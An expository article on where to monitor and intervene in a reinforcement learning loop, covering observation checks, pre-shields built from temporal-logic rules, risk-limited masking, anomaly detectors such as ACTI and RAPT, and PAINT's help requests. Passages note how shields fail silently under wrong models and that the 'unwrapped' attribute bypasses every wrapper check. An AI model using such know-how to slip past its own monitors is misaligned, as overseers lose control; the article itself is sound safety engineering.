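# Where to Monitor and Intervene in a Reinforcement Learning Loop: Before, During and After Action Selection

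## The reinforcement learning loop and the points where it can be monitored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulator or a physical machine. After each action, the environment returns an observation of its new state and a numerical reward. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build the Go program AlphaGo and have applied it to driving, manufacturing, trading and healthcare.

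In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trace the safety problem in reinforcement learning to exploration, because an agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them do harm. An agent that has stopped exploring and takes only the best actions it has found is still not guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones.

A hook is a point in the agent's cycle of observing, acting and learning where outside code or a person can read or change what passes through. A monitor is a component that reads at a hook and may raise an alarm, but changes nothing itself. An intervention is a change made at a hook to an observation, computation, action, reward or learning update. The overseer is the person or program that decides whether to intervene. The hook's position matters because the overseer can rule out an action before the agent chooses it, but can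 only influence what comes next once the action has reached the environment.

### The decision problem and how an agent learns it

Most research on these hooks describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

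The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps an observation to probabilities over actions, in symbols π(a | s). The agent's objective is the return, the sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later adds 0.729. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the action values of the best possible policy by correcting its current estimate after each step:

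Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the action's value as calculated from this step and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α is the fraction of that difference added to the estimate. Suppose the estimate for an action is 0.6, the agent takes it and receives −1, and the episode ends, so there is no future value to include. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is 0.6 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.6) = 0.44. The calculation needs a state, an action, a reward and a next state, which together make up the learning record. If outside code has altered any of these, the change affects the estimate.

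An agent's internal components depend on its algorithm. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) divide reinforcement learning methods into value-based methods, whose network estimates a value for each action so that the agent can choose the action with the highest value, and policy-based methods, whose network directly outputs an action or the probability of each action. Actor-critic methods train both a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic) that guides the policy's updates.

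An intervention can have longer-lasting effects during training than during deployment. During training, the agent explores and its policy keeps changing, so blocking an action or altering a reward also affects the policy in later episodes. Once engineers fix the policy for deployment, the loop no longer includes a learning update. An intervention then affects only the episode in progress, and the reward no longer influences behaviour, though a monitor can still read it.

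In many environments, the agent's observation contains only part of the state. A camera, for example, may show a road but not the car behind the bend. The formal name for such an environment is a partially observable Markov decision process. A monitor at the observation hook is missing the same information as the agent unless it has its own sensor.

### An agent beside lava

Researchers often use small grids with lava as a test problem. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) shows one with a reward of +1 at the goal and −200 in the lava. Pranger and Könighofer built one with slippery tiles in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the agent slides off course with probability 0.1. The example here is simpler, and its numbers are illustrative. An agent stands beside lava and can move right, down or left.

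| Action | Probability under the policy | Chance of ending in lava if the safest course follows |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Down | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Left | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The risk limit is 0.05, as in Pranger and Könighofer's sample code. Only moving right exceeds it, and the policy picks that action half of the time. If the agent samples one action from this policy and then follows the safest course, it reaches lava with probability 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.114, of which moving right contributes 0.100. Such a preference for a risky action is realistic. In a simulated delivery task with wind, Könighofer and colleagues found that an agent without a safeguard learned the shortest and narrowest path past the buildings, which had a relatively high risk of collision.

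The last column follows Pranger and Könighofer's definition of risk. For each state s′ that an action may lead to, let m(s′) be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from there. The risk of the action is then the average of these values over the possible next states:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

The sum runs over all s′. It describes what the agent can still avoid, but the agent may not avoid it. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a chain of states in which a risky action fails with probability 0.1 each time and the specification allows a total risk of 0.1 over four steps. The risky action passes the check at every step because a perfectly safe course is still available afterwards. An agent that takes it four times in a row fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 0.34. A limit of 0.05 on each decision can therefore allow a total risk above 0.05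 over the whole episode.

### One pass through the loop

A time step begins when the environment returns an observation, which outside code can read or alter before the policy receives it. The next point is the set of available actions, which here are right, down and left. A pre-shield works at this point by computing the permitted actions before the policy chooses one. The policy then turns the observation into action probabilities. To do this, its network computes many intermediate values, called activations, which code with access to the network can also read or change.

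The agent samples a proposed action, say right, from the probabilities. Before the action reaches the environment, a post-shield can check it and, if it is unsafe, replace it with another, such as left. The executed action is the one that reaches the environment, and it cannot be taken back. The environment then moves to its next state and returns a reward, which outside code can again read or change before it reaches the learner. The learner stores its learning record and updates the policy, either at once or after collecting a batch. If the overseer has replaced right with left, someone has to decide which action goes into the record. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that the critic learn from the executed action.

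| Hook | What outside code can read | What it can change | Access to the agent's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The data on their way to the policy | Features to hide, add or replace | No |
| Available actions | The legal actions and, with a model of the environment, the risk of each | The list of actions open to the policy | Partly: the algorithm must accept an action mask |
| Policy internals | Activations, action probabilities, estimated values | Activations or output probabilities | Yes |
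| Proposed action | The single action the policy chose | Whether it goes through, and what replaces it | No |
| Executed action | The action that took effect, and any difference from the proposal | Nothing in the action itself; code can still end the episode | No |
| Reward | The number the environment returned | Its size or sign, or an added penalty | No |
| Learning update | Learning records and changes in the policy's parameters | Which records count, what they contain, whether the update runs | Yes, to the learner's memory or code |

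An action mask lists which actions are allowed and which are forbidden, and sets the probability of the forbidden ones to zero. The entry is "partly" because some learning algorithms have no version that takes a mask as input. Neighbouring hooks also differ in workload, since a check on the available actions has to rate all three moves beside the lava, while a check on the proposed action has to rate only one.

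### Monitors, overseers and degrees of access

A monitor and an intervention can share a hook and most of their code. The difference is how the program's output is used. A program that computes 0.20 for the action right and writes a warning to a log is a monitor, but if the same program sends left to the environment, it intervenes. Similarly, if another component converts an alarm into a penalty on the reward, the alarm is part of an intervention.

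The overseer may be a person or a program. A person can judge situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but Abel and colleagues note that a real human in the loop faces a huge amount of work and can slow training unacceptably. They used programs instead of people in their experiments, so their results provide little evidence about human attention or error. Pranger and Könighofer's tool is automatic from the start. It computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and looks up the stored values as the agent runs. Manual oversight can also become automatic. In Abel and colleagues' scheme for small environments, the program stores each state-action pair that the person blocks and repeats the block on its own. The person can stop watching after every catastrophic action has come up once.

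An overseer with black-box access reads only the agent's inputs and outputs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) designed shields that need only this access. They made mild assumptions about the learner's inputs and outputs and none about its inner workings, so an engineer can replace the learning algorithm and keep the shield. An overseer with internal access can read more, especially the activations, but the method is then tied to a particular network or type of algorithm.

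"Black box" here describes only the agent. A shield may require no knowledge of the policy but still require a detailed model of the environment. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) states that methods with hard guarantees cannot be used without a model that covers the system's safety-relevant behaviour. In the lava example, the figure of 0.04 for down is accurate only if the model is. If the model omits a slippery tile, down passes the check and the agent may slide into the lava even though the safeguard is working as designed.

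### Three channels between agent and environment

Abel and colleagues describe a general way to oversee an agent without access to its internals. They treat the agent as a function L that takes a state and a reward and returns an action. The human is a function H that takes information, such as the history so far and a newly proposed action, and returns advice. A protocol program P sits between the agent and the environment. It has the same inputs and output as the agent, so it can replace the agent in the loop without any change to the environment, and it may call L, H or both internally. P can give full control to the agent by passing on L's action, or to the human by passing on H's, but the interesting programs lie between these extremes.

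P has three channels, which carry states to the agent, actions to the environment and rewards back to the agent. An overseer can manipulate one or more of them, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 families of intervention. Abel and colleagues call the three single-channel families state manipulation, action pruning and reward shaping, and leave the four combinations largely to future work.

Their own examples cross these boundaries. They list training in simulation under state manipulation. The program connects the agent to a simulator while a person watches, and the agent meets the real environment only when the person declares it ready. But the simulator also supplies the rewards, and the agent's actions never reach the real environment during this time, so the method uses all three channels. Their pruning procedure also sends the agent a penalty when it blocks an action. The list of seven correctly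 covers the possible combinations, but existing methods do not fit into it very neatly.

The three channels cover the observation, the proposed action and the reward in the table above, and P can log the executed action because P sends it. P can reach the policy internals and the learning update only indirectly, through the data it feeds to the learner. It cannot reach the list of available actions unless the agent accepts a mask. Abel and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. The agent cannot ask the human a useful question because it knows nothing of the arrangement, and the human cannot choose the most informative advice without knowing the agent's prior knowledge or learning method. The benefit is that the same program works with any learning algorithm, which is useful because researchers often try several on one problem.

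### How a wrapper implements the channels

A protocol program is usually written as a wrapper, which is code that encloses an environment and presents the same interface to the agent. Much of the field uses Gymnasium, an open-source library that succeeded OpenAI Gym. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main methods of an environment in this library. The reset method starts an episode and returns a first observation. The step method takes an action, computes the next state and returns the new observation and the reward. Since step is the only way to move the simulation forward, a wrapper around it handles every action the agent takes.

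The documentation by the Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, lists three common uses of a wrapper: to transform actions, observations or rewards. These are Abel and colleagues' three channels under other names. The Farama Foundation's *Implementing Custom Wrappers*, a tutorial, has a small example of each. One replaces the positions of agent and target with the target's position relative to the agent, another restricts a lunar lander to four fixed thrust commands, and a third clips the reward to a set range. A general wrapper can handle all three channels together:

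```python
class Guard(gymnasium.Wrapper):
    def reset(self, **kwargs):
        self.seen, info = self.env.reset(**kwargs)
        return edit_observation(self.seen), info

    def step(self, proposed):
        executed = check_action(self.seen, proposed)
        self.seen, reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(executed)
        info["executed_action"] = executed
        return (edit_observation(self.seen), edit_reward(reward),
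                terminated, truncated, info)
```

Beside the lava, `check_action` would receive "right", find a risk of 0.20 and return "left". The line that writes to `info` is easy to forget, but without it the training code has only the action it submitted, so it records "right" with the consequences of "left".

The code also provides a way to influence learning outside the three channels. The step method returns two flags that can end an episode. "Terminated" means that the task has reached a final state, so the learner sets all later value to zero. "Truncated" means that time ran out, so the learner uses its own estimate of the value that would have followed. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car. If the episode terminates at the finish line, the agent loses nothing by driving in a way that would crash the car just beyond it, whereas truncation gives the agent a reason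 to drive as though the race continued. An overseer that halts an agent at the edge of the lava has to set one of these flags, and the choice affects what the agent learns from the halt.

Wrappers can enclose other wrappers. The outermost one receives the agent's action first and the environment's observation last, so a logger outside `Guard` records proposed actions and a logger inside it records executed ones. The library also gives access to the bare environment through the `unwrapped` attribute, and any code that uses it bypasses every check.

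### Competing classifications

These methods have no standard classification. Alshiekh and colleagues classify shields by whether they come before or after the learner, and later work on shielding has kept this division. Krasowski and colleagues classify methods by whether they replace an unsafe action, project it onto the nearest safe one, or mask it out. Masking happens before the agent chooses an action, while replacement and projection happen afterward, so their scheme is consistent with the division by position but separates the methods that act after the choice into two groups.

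Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning classify methods by other criteria. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers, compared earlier surveys and found no consensus among them. He classifies methods by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and how they explain it. Qing and colleagues classify them by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. The first three correspond roughly to the monitoring points at the policy internals, the reward and the observation. The task has no corresponding point, and neither does Saulières's sequence of interactions, which spans many passes through the loop.

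Qing and colleagues object to one earlier scheme because its categories overlap. For example, a method that learns its policy as a readable program fits two of them. Sorting methods by hook, the place where code attaches, has the same problem because one method may well need several hooks. Abel and colleagues' pruning procedure acts on the action and the reward at once, and a wrapper like `Guard` works at three or more hooks.

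## Before the choice: checking observations and limiting the available actions

Before the policy chooses an action, an overseer can check or change its observations and limit its available actions. Outside code can alter the observations before they reach the policy, compare them with the training data, and switch to another controller if they look wrong. A pre-shield can forbid dangerous actions. Observation checks mostly rely on statistics from normal operation, while pre-shields rely on a model of what each action may lead to.

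### Changing what the agent observes

Code at the observation hook can hide features, correct a faulty reading or add information that the agent lacks. Alshiekh and colleagues' argument that a shielded agent still learns an optimal policy depends on added information. In one of their examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a water tank. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds, so whether the agent may close it depends on when it last opened. The agent cannot tell this from the water level. They therefore assume that the agent receives the shield's internal state along with the state of the environment. Otherwise the permitted actions would differ between visits to the same water level, and the agent could not predict them.

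Editing the observation does not restrict the agent's actions. A policy that receives a warning about lava can still move into it, and the warning helps only if the policy was trained to respond to it. Attackers can also edit observations. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) describes false data injection attacks on power grids, which alter sensor data in ways that conventional anomaly detection can miss.

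### Detecting unfamiliar observations

A trained policy returns an action for any input of the right format, even if the input is unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying such inputs. A detector for an image classifier can examine each picture separately, but checking each observation separately is often not enough in reinforcement learning, because an observation may look normal and still not match what the agent's last action should have produced.

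*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests eight detectors against nine faults in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with four engine commands. It trains the detectors on 30 clean episodes and introduces each fault a third of the way through 20 test episodes. Its main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step receives a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

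| Fault | Effect | AUROC of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random error in every reading | 0.999 |
| Mixed-up readings | Values of some sensors swap places in time | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings drop to zero at random | 0.998 |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and vary more | 0.997 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every change of state is larger than normal | 0.927 |
| Stuck actuator | The engine repeats an earlier command | 0.919 |
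| Gradual drift | Changes of state grow slowly larger | 0.869 |
| Delayed observations | Readings are up to ten steps old | 0.697 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Changes are larger only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |

The last two faults are hard to find because each observation is plausible by itself. For example, a reading from five steps ago was normal when it was taken. No detector was best in every case, so an engineer has to know which faults to expect before choosing one.

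The scores also depend on which clean steps the faulty steps are compared with. Many detectors output higher values late in an episode even when nothing is wrong, so comparing late faulty steps with early clean ones makes the detectors look better than they are. Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty step to the same time step in a clean episode with the same random seed. Under this comparison, the score of a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge fell to 0.54, close to chance.

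### How one detector works

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) present ACTI, a detector that scores whole transitions. For each trained policy, they recorded 30 clean episodes to train the detector's models, 20 to measure normal scores, 20 to set the alarm threshold and 20 for testing.

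ACTI has two neural networks. The forward network receives a state and an action and predicts how the state will change. The reverse network receives the new state and the same action and predicts the change back to the old state. The detector converts the two prediction errors into likelihoods, q_f and q_r, by comparing them with the errors that are usual in clean data. The raw score is the difference between their logarithms:

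iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

A fault may push this number up or down, and its normal value changes over an episode. The detector therefore measures its distance from the normal value at the same time step:

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores at step t. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the clean calibration scores.

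Suppose, with invented numbers, that z is about 0.8 on clean steps and the alarm threshold is 1.2. One odd step with z = 3 raises the 20-step average to (19 × 0.8 + 3) / 20 = 0.91, still below the threshold. If a fault raises z to 3 on every step, the average reaches 1.24 on the fourth faulty step and the alarm goes off. Averaging suppresses isolated spikes but delays detection. In tests at medium severity, lengthening the window from 1 step to 20 raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

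The detector can score a transition only after the new state arrives, so it can warn the overseer before the next choice but cannot stop the action that produced the odd transition. It also receives the action the policy commanded, which exposes a stuck actuator because the effect does not match the command. In a loop with a post-shield, every correction would cause the same mismatch, so the detector should receive the executed action instead.

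Across six simulated environments and four faults, ACTI had the highest average AUROC (0.958) of 15 detectors. At the calibrated threshold, it raised an alarm on 5.0% of clean steps and took an average of 11.1 steps to report a fault. Lowering the threshold to catch 95% of faulty steps raises the false alarm rate to 12.8% of clean steps. Even 5% is a lot for an automatic handover, because it means about 25 false alarms in a clean 500-step episode.

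Mittag and colleagues simulated three of the four faults by editing stored recordings, so the policy never acted on the corrupted readings. On delayed observations, ACTI reached an AUROC of only about 0.68 in the two environments tested. Mittag and colleagues recommend using only the forward network, which had a similar AUROC and reported faults 2.2 steps sooner than the version with both networks.

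### Handing over control

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) connects a detector to safety responses on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The monitor runs alongside the trained policy 50 times a second. A neural network with memory learns from simulated runs which sensor readings are normal, and gives an expected value and a spread for each one. The monitor computes how improbable the actual readings are. It raises an alarm if the improbability of any single reading, or the average across all readings, is far above the worst case in the calibration data. An alarm triggers a prepared response, such as a safe stop, a controlled fall or a recovery movement.

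Checking single readings matters because many faults affect only a few joints, and an average over the whole body can hide them. In Munn and colleagues' experiments, using the largest deviation instead of the average improved the detection score by 14.3%.

The evaluation of RAPT counts false alarms per episode, which is closer to an operator's experience than counting them per step. In simulation, with a false alarm in 0.5% of normal episodes, RAPT detected 67% to 75% of the faults, depending on the task, while the strongest competing detector found 30% to 44%. On the physical robot, RAPT detected 89% of the anomalies in a test with 63 anomalous and 15 normal runs. Fifteen normal runs are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, because a single false alarm would make the rate 6.7%.

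The calibration data determine what counts as abnormal. If engineers set the thresholds from simulated runs, the monitor also reports ordinary differences between the simulator and the robot, which is useful for debugging. For the hardware test, Munn and colleagues set the thresholds from three one-minute runs on the real robot, so that the monitor would report only new deviations.

Ordinary randomness also causes unnecessary handovers. Zhang designed a power grid controller that treats random variation, such as changes in demand or sunshine, separately from a lack of knowledge about the situation. It uses several versions of the critic, the network that estimates returns, and each version predicts a full distribution of outcomes. The spread within the predictions represents randomness, and disagreement among the versions represents lack of knowledge. If the disagreement about the policy's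 action passes a threshold, a conservative controller that solves an optimisation problem takes over. This check technically comes after the choice, because it scores the proposed action.

A handover can also depend on predicted danger. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system by Musau and colleagues that computes which states a vehicle or robot could reach within a short time. If the system finds an unsafe scenario, a safety controller takes over from the reinforcement learning controller.

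This approach works better than novelty detection for the agent beside the lava. The agent may have stood on that tile thousands of times during training, so the observation would be familiar and a novelty detector would raise no alarm, even though the policy moves right half of the time. But a harmless change in the colour of the walls could set off the alarm. A handover also helps only if the second controller handles the situation better than the policy. For a humanoid in mid-stride, stopping may cause a fall.

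### PAINT: requesting help in irreversible states

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to estimate whether an agent can still return from its current state to its starting states. A robot arm that has pushed an object off the table cannot return, and it makes no progress until someone puts the object back. Their method, PAINT, is meant to detect such states so that a person doesn't have to watch the whole training run.

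The classifier scores each state from 0 to 1, where 1 means reversible. When the score falls below 0.5, the agent requests a reset. It may first take some random actions, which provide more examples of irreversible states if the classifier is right. The person who resets the environment also labels the states since the last reset, and the classifier trains on all labels collected so far.

Labelling takes little work because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. The person first labels the middle state of the recording. If it is reversible, the first irreversible state must come later, so the person next labels the middle state of the second half, and so on. For a recording of 1,000 states, about ten labels are enough to find the first irreversible state and so determine the labels of all the others.

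PAINT also changes the learning update so that the agent learns to avoid irreversible states. If an action leads to one, the update sets the target for the action's value as if the agent would receive slightly less than the lowest possible reward at every step from then on. This target is (R_min − ε) / (1 − γ), where R_min is the lowest reward and ε sets the size of the penalty. With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the target is −1.

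In a simulated maze, PAINT used an average of 3,260 labels to cover all 200,000 states that the agent visited. In two simulated manipulation tasks, it required 80 and 124 resets, about one for every 25,000 steps. On a simulated running robot that could flip onto its back, PAINT reached its final performance after about 750 resets. A comparison method that received a correct label at every step needed roughly as many resets, but it used 3 million labels, while PAINT used about 8,700.

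With PAINT, the agent requests help once it is already in an irreversible state, which is too late for hazards like lava. The penalty teaches it to avoid such states only after it has visited some. The classifier can also be wrong. In the maze, it rated every region away from the path to the goal as irreversible, including regions that the agent could leave. Xie and colleagues point out a more serious error in tasks where irreversible states first appear late in training. The classifier may rate these states as reversible, and a stuck agent then goes a long time without requesting help.

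Reversibility-Aware Exploration, one of the methods compared with PAINT, uses no labels and instead learns from the agent's own experience whether a transition is more likely than its reverse. It needed considerably more resets than PAINT in the manipulation tasks. ACTI later compared forward and reverse transitions for a different purpose, where the reverse direction brought no measurable benefit. Unlike PAINT, RAPT and Zhang's controller respond to unfamiliar conditions rather than irreversible ones.

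### Building a pre-shield from a safety rule

To build a pre-shield, Alshiekh and colleagues start from a rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It extends ordinary logic with operators such as G, for "at every step", and X, for "at the next step". The rule for their water tank is:

```
G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
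∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)
```

The first two lines require that the tank never runs dry or overflows. The others require the valve to keep a new setting for three seconds, with one step per second.

A program translates the rule into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. At each step, the automaton reads the water level and the valve command and moves to its next state. Its states record whatever the rule depends on, in this case how recently the valve changed. Any violation leads to an error state.

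The shield also needs a coarse model of the tank. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The model lists the possible changes without their probabilities. It leaves out the heater, whose energy use the agent has to learn, because the heater doesn't affect safety. Such omissions keep the model small even when the real environment is complicated.

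The algorithm combines the automaton and the model into one system, which has 602 states for the water tank, and treats it as a game between the environment and the controller. In each turn, the environment picks any change the model allows, and the controller picks a valve command. The controller wins if the game never reaches the error state. To find the states from which the controller can win, the algorithm removes every state from which the environment can force an error, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The pre-shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a remaining state.

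The tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may flow in and none may flow out. From 93 litres, the level reaches at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100 and break the rule. Similarly, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres if the valve is closed for three seconds. Checking only the current water level would miss a bad decision, because the violation would come several steps later.

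Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. In their experiments, computing a shield took two seconds or less.

### Limiting the probability of harm

A shield of this kind forbids any action that might go wrong, which can be too strict. On slippery ground beside lava, every move could end in a slide, so the shield might have nothing to permit. Pranger and Könighofer instead limit the probability of harm. Their Python library, TempestPy, extends the risk formula from the lava example with a time limit of h steps:

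risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P^min(s′, h − 1)

P^min(s′, h − 1) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation, as before, but only within the next h − 1 steps. Their sample code sets h to 15. Suppose that moving down leads with probability 0.8 to a tile where P^min is 0.05, and otherwise to a tile where it is 0. The risk of moving down is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04, as in the lava example.

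The pre-shield permits all actions whose risk does not exceed the threshold δ:

permitted(s) = {a : risk(s, a) ≤ δ}

With δ = 0.05, the agent beside the lava may move down or left. With δ = 0.005, no action meets the threshold, since even moving left has a risk of 0.01. Pranger and Könighofer call such a state dangerous, and the shield then permits only the lowest-risk action or actions, in this case moving left. This rule always leaves the agent a legal move, but the shield may permit an action whose risk exceeds the threshold.

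Some hazards depend on other agents whose behaviour nobody can describe with probabilities. For these, TempestPy models the environment as a stochastic game and assumes that the other agents always make the most dangerous move. The computed risk is then an upper limit on the risk from any behaviour the model includes.

An engineer gives the library a model, a safety property and a threshold. During training, a wrapper translates each observation into a state of the model, looks up the precomputed risks and passes the permitted actions to the learning algorithm as an action mask. Engineers usually have to write the model and the translation themselves, but the library generates the model automatically for MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid environments.

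Pranger and Könighofer trained shielded and unshielded agents in two of these environments and averaged five runs for each setting. In one, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava. With δ set to 0.01 or 0.001, the shielded agents reached high rewards early in training and rarely slid into the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training, which an operator watching only its reward would not have noticed.

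In the other environment, an adversary patrolled the grid. The shielded agent, with δ = 0, soon learned to reach the goal and continued to avoid the adversary. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the number of times the adversary caught it rose steadily. Because the shield kept the shielded agent away from the adversary, that agent only had to learn the route. Both experiments used models generated from the environments, so they show how well shielding works with a correct model but not with a faulty one.

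### Masking the policy and the learning target

An action mask m(a) is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by its mask value and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π_m(a | s) = m(a) · π(a | s) / Σ m(a′) · π(a′ | s)

Beside the lava, the mask removes right. The probabilities of the remaining actions, down and left, add up to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The new probabilities are 0 for right, 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 for down and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for left, so down and left stay in the ratio three to two. If the agent then takes the safest course, the chance of ending in lava falls from 0.114 to 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.028.

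The learning update has to use the mask as well. Alshiekh and colleagues describe pre-shielding as a change to the decision problem, in which the unsafe actions no longer exist. In Q-learning, the target should therefore take the maximum only over the actions that the shield permits in the next state:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with a′ in permitted(s′)

Suppose the next state is the tile beside the lava, the reward is 0, γ is 0.9, and the current estimates are 0.9 for right, 0.6 for down and 0.5 for left. The standard target would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the agent cannot move right from this tile. The correct target uses the highest estimate among the allowed actions, which gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the target included the blocked action, the error could persist indefinitely, because the agent would never get the experience needed to lower the estimate for right.

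Policy-based algorithms have a similar problem. TempestPy used a maskable version of PPO in its slippery and adversarial experiments. PPO compares an action's current probability with its probability when the agent chose it. If the agent chose to move down with a masked probability of 0.6, but the update computed 0.3 from the unmasked policy, PPO would treat the probability as having halved even though the policy hadn't changed. The training code should therefore store each mask with the learning record.

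Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning algorithms that converge in ordinary Markov decision processes also converge with a shield, because the shielded problem is also a Markov decision process. Their argument requires the shield's behaviour to depend only on information available to the learner, so they add the shield's state to the observation. The resulting policy is optimal only among policies that obey the shield. The agent also never tries the forbidden actions during training, so an engineer who later removes the shield has no reason to expect the agent to avoid them.

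### When the guarantee fails

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model, and one wrong number can be enough to invalidate it. The calculation for moving down used a P^min of 0.05 for the next tile. If the true value is 0.10, the risk is 0.08 instead of 0.04. This exceeds the limit, but the mask still permits the move.

In the game version, a wrong model can disable the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 3 litres per second, the shield moves to a state in which the controller has already won, and it then permits every action. The shield gives no warning of this, but the burst proves that the model is wrong, so a monitor could use it as an alarm and trigger a handover.

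The translation from observations to model states can fail even if the model is correct. If the translation rounds the agent's position to the wrong tile, the shield looks up the risks of a different tile. A faulty sensor can mislead both the policy and the shield, because they depend on the same reading. Novelty detection helps here, since sensor noise and dropout are among the faults that detectors find most reliably. A delayed position reading is much harder to detect and could mislead a shield just as badly.

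The other common objection to shielding is the effort it takes. Pranger and Könighofer describe modelling as the main remaining obstacle. An engineer needs to know a specialised modelling language and decide which details of the environment matter for safety. Their tool also stores every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces. Alshiekh and colleagues consider some form of model unavoidable whenever the set of safe actions depends on the state. However, they require only a cautious approximation, which can be much simpler than the environment as long as it leaves out nothing that could cause a violation.

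An alternative is to learn the missing knowledge from data and update it as the agent gains experience. ACTI's networks learn how an environment behaves from 30 recorded episodes, typically after about seven seconds of training. But those episodes come from a competent policy during normal operation, so they contain little or no information about what happens after a dangerous action, which a shield needs. PAINT's classifier does learn about harmful states and improves with each reset, but only because the agent enters such states during training.

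A learned component also provides a weaker guarantee. Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how much return an agent can lose when the reversibility estimates are off by at most e:

largest loss = 2e (R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

For rewards between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1, e = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2.2 out of a possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the bound is 220, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 100. The bound also covers only the return, not the number of irreversible mistakes. Learning can therefore replace a handwritten model where a simulator or a manual reset makes mistakes tolerable, but not where even one mistake is unacceptable.

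## During the choice: reading and changing the policy's internal computation

In a forward pass, a policy network computes its action probabilities layer by layer. The intermediate values can indicate which action the agent is likely to take, sometimes several steps ahead, and changing them can alter that choice.

### What a monitor can read before the action

The action probabilities are the easiest values to interpret. When the agent is beside the lava, the policy gives the action "right" a probability of 0.5, and a monitor can report this on every visit. A check on the proposed action raises an alarm only when the agent samples "right", which happens on about half of visits.

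A sudden fall in the value estimates can indicate trouble, but only if the reward function penalises it. The activations contain far more information, but they are unlabelled. Planning agents also have a search tree, which records the future moves they simulated before choosing.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared how well data from an agent's internal computation predict its behaviour. They trained four agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. A separate network then predicted each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, an agent that searches with a learned model of the environment, accuracy was 40% when the predictor received only the current state and action. It rose to 87% when the predictor also received the sequence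 of moves that the search had visited most. The remaining errors are unsurprising, because MuZero searches again at every step and may change its plan.

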